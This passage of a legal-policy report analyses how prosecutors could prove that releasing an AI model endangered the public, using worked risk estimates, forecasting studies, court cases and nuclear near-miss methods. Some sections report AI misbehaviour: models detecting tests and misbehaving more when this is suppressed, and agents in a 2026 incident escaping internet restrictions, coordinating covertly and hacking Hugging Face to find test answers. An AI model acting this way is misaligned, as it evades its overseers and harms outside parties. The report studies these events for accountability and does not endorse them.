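A model may behave better when it can detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of such detection in the internal activity of six models. In each model, a simple statistical tool could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the tool would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

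A model can recognize that it is being tested without behaving differently, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other research in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Testers cannot resolve the question by reading a model's written reasoning, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

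In court, the possibility that a model recognized a test mostly weakens results that suggest the model is safe. If the model refused to help with an obviously artificial attack, the prosecutor can say that it might have helped with a realistic one. If it completed the attack, it has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the attack was real. The developer's one good reply is that a model might agree to take part in a harmless exercise and still refuse a real intruder. Repeating the test with a more realistic request and the released safeguards in place would check this.

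### The version that reached the public

Developers often keep changing a model after testing it. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment and later received a newer version. AISI found that the newer version was better at cyberattacks and was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A developer that relied on the earlier test would have underestimated the newer version.

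Changes can also make a model safer. After its trial of the model, Amazon trained it to resist the radiological requests and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. A prosecutor who quoted only the first result would be describing a version of the model that Amazon never released to the public, and Amazon could answer with the follow-up results.

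In the hospital case, the managers added safeguards after reading the testers' report. The testers had tested the model without those safeguards, so the prosecutor needs new tests of the version that the public could use. If the developer never tested that version, it had no evidence at release that the safeguards worked.

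## Estimating the harm a deployment added

The prosecutor can use tests of the version that was available to the public to estimate how often its safeguards fail. She then has to convert that failure rate into a risk to patients and work out how much of the risk came from the release. Attackers were targeting hospitals before the model existed, so a court should not blame the developer for all of the risk.

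### A worked estimate

Every number in this example is invented. Each year, 20 people each make one serious attempt to disable a hospital's systems. The model's safeguards fail for 10% of them, so 2 attackers get its help. An attacker has a 5% chance of success with the model's help and a 1% chance without it. Most successful attacks delay treatment and kill few people or none, but 2% of them cause mass death.

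With the model released, the expected number of mass-death attacks per year is:

(2 × 0.05 + 18 × 0.01) × 0.02 = 0.0056

Without it, all 20 attackers would have had the lower chance:

20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004

The deployment therefore added an expected 0.0016 mass-death attacks a year, or an average of one every 625 years. When the expected number is this small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one attack in a year.

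The total risk is 1.4 times the baseline, the risk that would have existed without the deployment. That is less than the doubling that English courts sometimes look for when the cause of an illness is unknown. But an endangerment law could set an absolute threshold instead. If it forbade adding more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of mass death, this release would violate it.

The law should also specify whether the threshold applies to the added risk or to the total. If the limit were a total of 0.005, the release would take the risk over the limit, even though more than two-thirds of that risk existed before the release.

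The ratio and the added risk need different evidence. Let *N* be the number of attackers, *f* the share who get past the safeguards, *a* the chance of success with the model, *b* the chance without it, and *m* the share of successes that cause mass death. Then:

added risk = *N* × *f* × (*a* − *b*) × *m*

total risk ÷ baseline = 1 + *f* × (*a* − *b*) ÷ *b*

The number of attackers and the share causing mass death cancel out of the second formula. An expert could therefore get the figure of 1.4 from tests of the safeguards and a controlled trial, without knowing either. But the added risk, which is the figure that shows how dangerous the release was, requires all five inputs.

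### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Invented value | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 20 | Police and security-company records | Attackers who failed or hid are missing |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | Tests of the released version, the developer's logs | Testers may be more or less persistent than attackers |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.05 | Controlled trials, simulated attacks | Simulated hospitals may have no defenders |
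| Chance of success without it | 0.01 | The trial's comparison group, past attacks | Attackers' other tools keep changing |
| Share of successes causing mass death | 2% | Records of past outages, doctors' testimony | Few examples, or none |

Researchers have started to build estimates like this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They took figures for the world without AI from police forces, security companies and past cases, then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system with given scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

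To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divided it into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. Small changes in the chance of success at each step therefore have a large effect on the result. An attack with ten steps succeeds about 11% of the time if the attacker has an 80% chance at each step, and about 20% of the time if AI raises that chance to 85%. An expert who estimates 85% for every step when the true figure is 80% will make an error as large as that increase.

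In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk. No single factor explained the increase, and in some cases AI raised the risk partly by bringing in more attackers. The worked estimate holds the number of attackers at 20, which may understate the risk the deployment added. If the release tempted another 10 people to try, the total would be 0.0084, or 2.1 times the baseline, even with the same model and safeguards.

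A prosecutor could use Murray and colleagues' method but not their results. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In the worked estimate, that would be like setting the safeguards' failure rate at 100%, which raises the total risk to 0.02. They also measure harm only in dollars. They treat hospitals, like banks and shops, as targets for theft and extortion, while their two models of sabotage concern infrastructure such as power and water. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now, and any competent defence lawyer would cite that advice in court.

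### How errors multiply

An expert might be wrong by a factor of three, in either direction, about each of four quantities: the number of attackers, the share who get past the safeguards, how much the model improves their chances, and the share of successes that cause mass death. If all four guesses are three times too low, the true added risk is 81 times the estimate, or about 0.13 a year. If all four are three times too high, it is about 0.00002 a year, or one in 50,000.

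Independent errors partly cancel, because the expert is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time. Four independent errors of this size combine into a factor of about nine instead of 81, so the range narrows to between 0.0002 and 0.014. But the errors may well be linked, since an expert who overrates attackers will probably overestimate both how many there are and how many get past the safeguards.

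Experts usually combine uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from the range the expert thinks plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of answers. If it picks each value independently when the errors are linked, the range will be too narrow. Murray and colleagues ran the simulation separately for each expert and then combined the results, which at least keeps each expert's pessimistic guesses together. Lawyers on either side should ask how the other side's expert accounted for linked errors.

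A higher chance of success without the model raises the baseline risk and lowers the added risk. This table varies only that chance and keeps everything else in the worked estimate the same.

| Chance of success without the model | Baseline per year | Added risk per year | Total ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0016 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.0008 | 1.07 |

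Between the first row and the last, the added risk falls by a little more than half, while the ratio falls from more than three to nearly one. Two honest experts who disagreed only about what attackers can do without the model could therefore tell the jury that it more than tripled the risk or that it hardly changed it. Their estimates of the added risk would be much closer.

### When one rare disaster dominates

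So far the estimate covers the number of mass-death attacks but not how many people they would kill. If the legal test is expected harm, someone has to estimate the deaths too, and that figure will depend mostly on the worst case.

Suppose an ordinary successful attack kills one patient on average and a mass-death attack kills 500 (these numbers are invented too). The average successful attack kills about 11 people, and 10 of those 11 deaths come from the 2% of attacks that cause mass death. If the expert decides a mass-death attack would kill 5,000 instead, the average rises to 101. The deployment's expected toll rises from about 0.9 to about 8 deaths a year, even though nobody has learned anything new about the other 98% of attacks, the only ones likely to have left records.

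GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns results from tests of AI systems into an estimate of epidemic risk by combining past cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

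Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths for the average epidemic in this calculation. If the average epidemic killed 100,000 people, the same rise in probability would mean only 850 expected deaths a year. A lawyer who quoted the 12,000 in court would have to explain that it is an average over very unequal years, because at a risk of 1% a year, about 99 years in 100 would pass without any such epidemic.

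Legislators can avoid part of this problem by setting a minimum severity, as California and New York did with their figure of more than 50 deaths. The prosecutor then has to prove only the chance of passing that minimum. Experts who disagree about whether a terrible attack would kill 500 people or 5,000 can still agree that it would kill more than 50. She still needs evidence for the 2%, which is the weakest input in the estimate. She could ask doctors how long an intensive care unit can manage without its computers, and engineers how many hospitals use the same software and could fail together. Their answers would give the number some basis, but it would still be partly guesswork.

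### Asking experts to forecast

When records are insufficient, researchers ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates separately, discuss their disagreements, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues did this with nine cybersecurity specialists for one of their nine models. The specialists' estimates of how AI would change the probabilities were fairly close. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from an attack, probably because quantities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

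For the other models, the researchers used language models to play the part of experts and had one human expert check for implausible answers. Where they had estimates from both language models and people, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower and had narrower ranges, but the narrower ranges are not evidence that those estimates were right.

The best-known study of AI and epidemics is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical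 laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The difference between the two forecasts, 1.2 percentage points, is an unreliable estimate of the risk that AI adds. The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already allows for whatever AI they expected by then, and the risk without AI might be lower. The forecasters were also asked what they would expect if AI reached that level early in 2026, not what the AI itself would cause. If AI improves that fast, other biological tools may be improving fast as well, and could explain part of the rise. Even if AI caused the whole rise, the estimate would cover AI systems in general, whereas a court has to judge one release by one developer.

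Jurors will also want to know whether these forecasters are usually right. They have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

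Forecasts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2010s, several carmakers and technology companies predicted that self-driving cars would be common by about 2020, which was years too early.

The participants in the study underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Unlike benchmark scores, attacks depend on what criminals choose to do, so the same forecasters could have overestimated how likely people were to use AI to kill. Their forecasts of catastrophes are almost impossible to check. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%, so decades could pass without revealing which forecast was right.

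Forecasters also disagree about catastrophes, even after long discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces results from a forecasting tournament that asked about a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of all people. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.25%, and the median expert put it at 1.22%. A legal threshold of a 1% chance would fall between the two. For 2100, the figures were 4% and 10.25%.

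A trial comes after the release, so experts can test what the model could do instead of forecasting it. They need forecasts only for the later steps, such as how many people would misuse a dangerous ability. The forecasters' mistakes about timing may help the developer if the legal standard is what a reasonable person would have believed. If most experts thought a dangerous ability was five years away, a developer that failed to look for it seems less careless. That argument would not help in the hospital case, because the developer's own testers had looked for the ability and reported it.

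### Compared with what?

The worked estimate compares the release with a world in which attackers have no such model. The developer would prefer other comparisons. It could point out that attackers already had a rival company's model, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The prosecutor might choose a different one again, the same model with proper safeguards. More invented numbers show how much this matters:

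- The rival's model gives an attacker a 0.04 chance of success, and the same two attackers who get past the developer's safeguards also get past the rival's.
- The open-weight model gives all 20 attackers a 0.03 chance.
- Proper safeguards would have failed for 1% of attackers instead of 10%.

| Baseline | Risk without the charged conduct | Risk with it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 0.0040 | 0.0056 | 0.0016 |
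| A rival's model | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.0004 |
| An open-weight model | 0.0120 | 0.0128 | 0.0008 |
| Same model, proper safeguards | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0014 |

The open-weight row has by far the highest total risk, but the developer adds only half as much risk as in the first row. When dangerous models are already widely available, each new one adds little risk, so a rule based only on added risk would become more lenient as the world became more dangerous.

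The rival's row depends heavily on who gets past the safeguards. If only a few skilled attackers can, they can do it with both models, and the new model gives them only a slightly better tool. But if getting past the safeguards is mostly luck, an attacker who fails with the rival's model might succeed with this one. If attackers have an independent 10% chance of getting past each model's safeguards, the developer's release adds almost 0.0015, nearly as much as if the rival's model did not exist. The developer's lawyers should therefore have to show more than that a rival's model scored well on the same benchmark. Experts could test which case applies by trying the requests that worked on one model on the other.

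The right baseline depends on the law. Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no useful AI as the baseline, which makes sense for measuring the effect of AI as a whole. If the law bans releasing a dangerous model, the natural baseline is the world as it was on the day of release, including rivals' models that attackers could use. If the law punishes releasing a model without adequate safeguards, the baseline should be the same model released with them. The appeal judges in Joseph Thorn's asbestos case similarly compared his workers' risk with that of lawful asbestos removal.

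California's exclusion for information already available outside AI models lets a developer argue that a search engine would have given the same help, but not that a rival's AI model would have.

Comparing the release with a properly safeguarded one also has a practical advantage. Both versions face the same attackers, hospitals and rival products, so much of the uncertainty about these affects both equally. The prosecutor mainly has to show what the better safeguards would have achieved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against bypassing the models' safeguards and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. But the experts judged those measures together, so the study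 doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from the AI companies' measures.

The developer could also ask the court to count the attacks its model prevents, since hospitals may use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. In the worked estimate, the release would make patients safer overall if those repairs reduced every attacker's chance of success by more than about 29%. This is a fair argument if the legal test is the net change in risk, but the developer would need evidence that hospitals made the repairs. A court might also ask why the developer could not have given the model to hospitals first.

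### "Someone else would have released it"

The developer's lawyers may also argue that, even if no comparable model existed on the day of the release, another company was about to publish one. This is weaker than pointing to a model that attackers already had, because it relies on a prediction. If the prediction is right, it limits how long the added risk lasts. If a rival would have published an equally dangerous model three months later, the developer added only about three months of risk, or 0.0004 in the worked estimate. That risk is still real, and the period could be longer if the rival had better safeguards or hurried only because the developer had gone first.

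If a company could escape all responsibility by showing that another company would have released a dangerous model anyway, then two companies that each planned to release one could cite each other's plans, and neither would be responsible. A getaway driver would still be guilty even if he proved that three friends had offered to drive instead.

Canadian courts take the other version, in which the danger already existed, much more seriously. In November 1991 Harold Williams learned that he had HIV. He hid it from his girlfriend and kept having unprotected sex with her for another year. She later tested positive, and he admitted that he had infected her, but he had probably done so before he knew he had the virus. In *R. v. Williams* (2003), Justice Ian Binnie of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prosecution could not prove that Williams had endangered her life after he learned of his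 infection, because by then she might already have had HIV. Binnie gave the example of a gunman who shoots at a man he thinks is asleep but who has already died of natural causes, which is not murder.

Clyde Wells, the chief justice of Newfoundland, had disagreed when the case was in his court. He thought it was enough that the woman might still have been uninfected. Binnie replied that this would reverse the burden of proof, because Williams could then escape conviction only by showing for certain that she already had the virus. In an AI case, a court that followed Binnie's reasoning would require the prosecutor to prove that attackers did not already have an equally good tool, or that the new model made things worse anyway. The developer would not have to prove that attackers already had such a tool.

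She might manage the second. A doctor in the *Williams* case had suggested that someone with HIV could still catch a drug-resistant strain from their partner. The prosecution did not pursue this, and Binnie left it open for a future case with better evidence. Similarly, a model that could do something existing tools could not, such as break into a particular brand of drug-dispensing system, would put hospitals in new danger even if attackers already had other AI models.

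The court still upheld Williams's conviction for *attempted* aggravated assault, because he had done everything he could to expose her to the virus. A charge of attempt would seldom work against an AI developer, because it requires intent. A developer that released a model for profit, knowing about the danger, did not intend anyone to attack a hospital.

### Relying on other people's safeguards

Hospitals have their own defences, such as backups, security staff and paper records. Even if the model's safeguards failed, the developer could argue that it had good reason to expect these defences to hold. A Canadian case about donated blood is relevant to this argument.

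James Thornton gave blood to the Red Cross although he knew that it contained HIV antibodies. A court convicted him of common nuisance, a crime that involves endangering the public, and sentenced him to 15 months, according to a press index at the University of Saskatchewan Library. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed his appeal in June 1993. Its ruling, which HIV Justice Network's *Canada* (1993) reproduces, held that Thornton had a duty of care in giving his blood, that he broke it by not disclosing the antibodies, and that he "obviously endangered" the public.

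The court did not mention screening or give any figure for the risk. But Grant (2008), in *The Boundaries of the Criminal Law*, a study of Canadian HIV prosecutions, points out that the chance of the blood getting into the supply was "very small". She thinks the danger to the public was more direct than in the cases about sex. The ruling therefore weakly supports the view that other people's precautions do not excuse someone who relies on them. The support is weak because the judges did not discuss the point.

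Campaigners against these prosecutions think the size of the risk should matter. In *Bad Blood*, Hatt, Beaumont and Bernard (2022) found at least 20 cases worldwide since 1987, and argue that routine screening means the prosecutions serve no public health purpose. They cite a French estimate that HIV passes to a patient in only 1 in 11.6 million donations. That figure covers all donations, and almost all donors do not have HIV. The relevant risk in a case like Thornton's is that of a donation from someone who does, which must be higher. It could still be tiny, because tests are good at finding antibodies and Thornton's blood already contained them.

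Some legislatures avoid the question by making the donation itself a crime. POZ, a magazine about HIV, reports that between 2001 and 2023 Indiana prosecutors charged 18 people with HIV with 21 violations of the state's donation law, all for trying to give plasma. Under such a law, prosecutors don't have to estimate how well the plasma centre's tests work. But the law also punishes people whose donations may never have had a realistic chance of reaching a patient.

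For a law that does require danger, it is sensible to count other people's safeguards in the estimate, but only once. The 0.05 chance of success in the worked estimate is already low partly because hospitals defend themselves, so the developer cannot use those defences to reduce the estimate again.

The estimate must also account for hospitals that are less well protected than the best. Hatt and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures showing that at least 99.8% of donated blood in high- and middle-income countries goes through basic quality-controlled screening, compared with 80.3% in low-income countries. The same donation is more dangerous where screening is patchy. Similarly, a publicly released model can reach attackers whose targets include poorly defended hospitals, and attackers will probably look for those hospitals first.

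Blood services ask donors about their health as well as testing their blood, so Thornton's silence also left the Red Cross with only the test to rely on. The AI developer did something similar if it kept its testers' warning about hospitals to itself. Hospitals that had seen the warning could have disconnected their drug-dispensing systems from the internet before the release, and the developer could then more plausibly claim to have relied on them.

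## What near misses and a clean record prove

The developer in the hospital case can answer all these estimates by arguing that the model has been public for a year and has hurt nobody. Jurors can understand this argument without an expert. Its strength depends on how much harm the prosecutor estimates the model would cause in a year.

### A year without an attack

The worked estimate was 0.0056 mass-death attacks a year with the model and 0.004 without it. The chance of a year with no such attack is about 99.4% if the estimate is right, and about 99.6% if the model added no risk. Suppose a juror starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely. After learning of the clean year, she should lower the chance that the prosecutor's expert is right from 50% to 49.96%.

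The developer can make a slightly stronger case by counting every successful attack on a hospital, because the estimate treats such attacks as 50 times as common as those that cause mass death. The chance of a year without any successful attack is about 75% if the expert is right and 82% if the model added no risk. The same juror's belief that the expert is right would fall from 50% to about 48%.

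A clean record is much stronger evidence against a prosecutor who claims that harm is likely.

| Yearly risk the prosecutor claims | Chance of 1 clean year if she is right | 5 clean years | 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56% | 99.4% | 97% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

If she claimed a 50% risk each year, five clean years would make the claim very hard to believe. But if she claimed 0.56%, even ten clean years would be likely. By the 95% standard used earlier for clean test runs, one clean year excludes only yearly risks above 95%, and excluding a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean years. A clean record can therefore refute a claim of frequent harm but not a claim of rare catastrophe. It can't support a claim of rare catastrophe either, because a clean year would be about as likely if the true risk were a hundred times smaller.

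The developer would do better to count something more common than disasters. If its logs show that 400 people seriously tried to get the model's help with computer intrusion of any kind, and the safeguards stopped all of them, the failure rate is probably below 0.75%, compared with the 10% in the worked estimate. The added risk would then fall to less than a tenth of the original figure. The prosecutor could reply that people who attack hospitals may be more skilled than those 400, or that the logs omit people who got past the safeguards.

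### When a jury may hear about a clean record

American courts have often heard this argument from manufacturers sued over machine injuries, who point out that nobody had been hurt before. Paul Forrest was clearing a paper jam at a mill in November 1999 when two multi-ton rollers caught his arm and injured him permanently. He sued Beloit, which had designed the machine. At trial, Beloit's lawyers got two long-serving mill workers to testify about the lack of earlier accidents on it, and the jury found for Beloit.

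In the Third Circuit's *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation* (2005), the judges ordered a new trial because the jury should not have heard that testimony. They said that a manufacturer usually has to show three things before it can rely on an absence of accidents:

- *Similarity*: the record covers substantially identical products in similar use.
- *Breadth*: the court knows how many units the company sold and how much people used them.
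- *Awareness*: the company would probably have known about earlier accidents if there had been any.

Beloit had sold these machines to many mills over several decades but kept no records of injuries, so nobody could tell whether one mill's experience was typical. The lack of records was also largely why Forrest could not answer the testimony with examples of other accidents. The judges repeated a point from earlier cases, that there is always a first victim.

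Other manufacturers have met the requirements. In *Spino v. Tilley* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the president of a ladder company testify that it had sold over 100,000 identical ladders and that its claims log contained no similar accident. In another case that the Third Circuit cites, the company had sold only 87 similar products in fifteen years. Both companies could tell the jury about a perfect record, but the ladder company's record is much stronger evidence. If the companies would have heard of every accident, the ladder record rules out an accident rate above about 3 in 100,000, while the other rules out only rates above about 3 in 100.

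The AI developer would have to show that the model and its safeguards stayed much the same throughout the year. If it strengthened the safeguards in the second month, most of the clean record comes from a safer product than the one it released. It could easily prove that millions of people used the model, but the relevant number is how many tried to misuse it. The hardest thing to show would be that it would have learned of any harm. Attackers do not report their successes to the developer, and a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may never learn which tools the intruder used.

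These cases were all civil, and a criminal court may be reluctant to stop a defendant from mentioning a year without harm. But the prosecutor could still use the three requirements in cross-examination, by asking how the company would have found out about any harm.

The judges in *Forrest* also worried that testimony about an absence of accidents leaves out near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. They thought evidence of near misses would be "highly probative of the existence of a danger", but recognized that it is extremely hard to get, partly because a person who escapes injury by luck may not notice the danger.

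### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses near misses to estimate the probability of a meltdown. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Meltdowns are too rare to measure the risk by counting them, so the programme studies events that could have led to one.

Nuclear plants must send the NRC a report when certain equipment fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), reviewers fully examine 300 to 400 of these reports a year and set aside about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant that contains the many sequences of failures that could damage the reactor's core. The analyst changes the model to match what went wrong, then calculates the chance that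 enough of the remaining equipment and staff responses would also have failed for the core to be damaged.

If something set off an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the chance of core damage given that emergency. If equipment was broken but no emergency occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the time it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

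The most recent significant precursor in the 2020 document is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 the plant reported cracks in the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor vessel, and damage to the vessel's lid, but the core was unharmed. If the lid had given way, cooling water would have escaped and the emergency system would have had to pump it back in. But debris could have clogged the sump that collects the water, and the emergency pumps might have failed too. The NRC analysed these faults together and estimated that they added 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

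An earlier event at the same plant shows why near misses are worth studying. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the NRC later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after that event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and part of the core melted. A record that counted only accidents would have left out the Davis-Besse event.

A court could not simply borrow this method to judge one defendant. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose has been to measure the risk from all operating plants over a period, not the risk from individual ones. The method can also be slow. About two years after the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC had only a preliminary analysis out for peer review. The results are estimates from a model, but the plant's owner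 gets 60 days to comment on any analysis that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 or more. A judge could similarly let an AI developer challenge the inputs before a trial.

### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose that during the otherwise clean year in the hospital case, an intruder used the model to break into a hospital's network, but a technician noticed and disconnected him before he reached the system that controls drug dispensing. An analyst following the NRC's method would ask how likely it was that all the remaining barriers would fail. The developer would call the incident proof that hospital defences work, and jurors may agree.

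| Remaining barrier | Invented chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Staff notice the intruder in time | 20% |
| The drug-dispensing system is separate from the rest of the network | 25% |
| Staff catch wrong doses before patients come to harm | 10% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is close to the figure for Davis-Besse. The technician noticed the intruder, but the analyst still gives that barrier a 20% chance of failure because it might have failed on another night. The analyst treats the technician's success as luck that does not remove the danger, just as the Pennsylvania judges treated the misfired cartridge.

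The calculation needs hospital logs that show how far the intruder got and developer logs that show what help the model gave. If the intruder already knew how to get in and used the model only to translate a document, the near miss is real but has nothing to do with the release.

The analyst also needs to know what the barriers are and how often each one fails. Nuclear plants test their emergency generators every month, so engineers know roughly how often the generators fail to start. Hospitals could run similar drills, but few attacks or drills have tested whether nurses would catch wrong doses during an attack. The barriers may also share weaknesses. If any intruder skilled enough to avoid notice can also reach the drug-dispensing system, the second barrier adds no protection and the chance of disaster is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 200.

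Attacks also differ from equipment failures because intruders choose where to attack. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme, so its long experience with the method does not show that it works for deliberate attacks. The method would be better suited to an AI system that makes mistakes while running hospital equipment than to a model that helps attackers.

Even if the 1 in 200 is right, it is the chance of disaster after the break-in. To get the yearly risk, the analyst has to multiply it by the number of such break-ins expected in a year. One break-in in one year is compatible with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 a year, so the yearly risk could be from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. If the legal threshold is 1 in 1,000, it falls within that range, so the prosecutor has not proved her case.

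Five independent break-ins of the same kind would be far stronger evidence. The average would then be at least 1.6 a year, again at the 95% level, which puts the yearly risk above 1 in 125. If the barriers' failure rates are correct and the model made the break-ins possible, the prosecutor could show that the risk exceeded the threshold even though no patient had been hurt.

She could use the second version of the NRC's calculation if a safeguard had failed without anyone exploiting it. If a faulty update switched off all the model's safeguards for 30 days, all 20 of the year's attackers in the worked estimate could get the model's help instead of 2, but only for a twelfth of the year. The fault would add about 0.0012 expected mass-death attacks, or a chance of about 1 in 850. That is three-quarters of the risk the release itself added in a whole year.

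### The break-in at Hugging Face

A well-documented AI near miss happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how AI agents running on these models reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

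The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems, which real security staff were defending. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The break-in did some harm to Hugging Face, but it was a near miss for harm on the scale that the American AI laws cover.

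The incident is better evidence of ability than a simulated attack, because no lawyer can object that the target was undefended. It would help a prosecutor most against a developer whose own model matched the ones involved. It is also evidence of what developers should have known. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. A developer that released a comparable model in the spring of 2026 could still say that nobody had imagined such an attack, but it would be hard to say that about a model released in the autumn.

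The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk from a model released to the public. A model that OpenAI had built only for internal research carried out most of the attack, and the test ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' models. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. That figure would be a good defence against a charge that a released model might launch attacks by itself. It is a weaker defence in the hospital case, because it measures what models do unprompted, and someone attacking a hospital would be trying to defeat the safeguards.

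How near the miss was depends on the harm in question. The agents came very close to stealing more data, but they would have had to do something quite different to cause deaths. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Some agents refused to take part. Estimating the chance that the incident would kill somebody would require an estimate of how likely the agents were to damage a system that people's lives depended on, and the published accounts don't provide one.

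The timeline also shows how a company can have a clean record without knowing what its models are doing. An agent left its first message for the others on 12 May. An internal team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access late that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after the break-in. If someone had asked those managers in June whether any models had escaped their restrictions, they might honestly have said no.

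### Reports that the law requires

A prosecutor will learn about most near misses only if somebody has to report them. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

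Mission Local reports that an official from that office told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the incidents on California's list count only if they involve death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but this excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. LawAI, a research organization, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered a duty to report in any of the three states. The public knows the details because OpenAI and outside investigators published them.

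California's list would therefore miss many of the events most useful for proving danger without harm. The NRC could not run its precursor programme if plants had to report only injuries and meltdowns. New York's original RAISE Act came closer to the nuclear model. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's summary of that version, describes a duty to report within 72 hours any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amended Act uses California's term, "critical safety incident".

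The reports may also be hard for others to use. The California Business and Professions Code exempts them from the state's public records law, so a hospital or an independent researcher cannot demand to see them. Some secrecy is justified because a report may explain how to repeat an attack. But experts need reports from many developers to estimate failure rates, and a court may have only the defendant's. The attorney general can still demand documents directly. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) covers one such demand.

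Reporting duties can also make careful developers look bad, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find and report more near misses than one that hardly looks, even if its models are safer. The prosecutor should therefore compare near-miss rates only between developers that search equally hard. If a developer reports nothing, the prosecutor should first ask what records it kept, as the Third Circuit did with Beloit.

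## Getting risk experts and test results admitted

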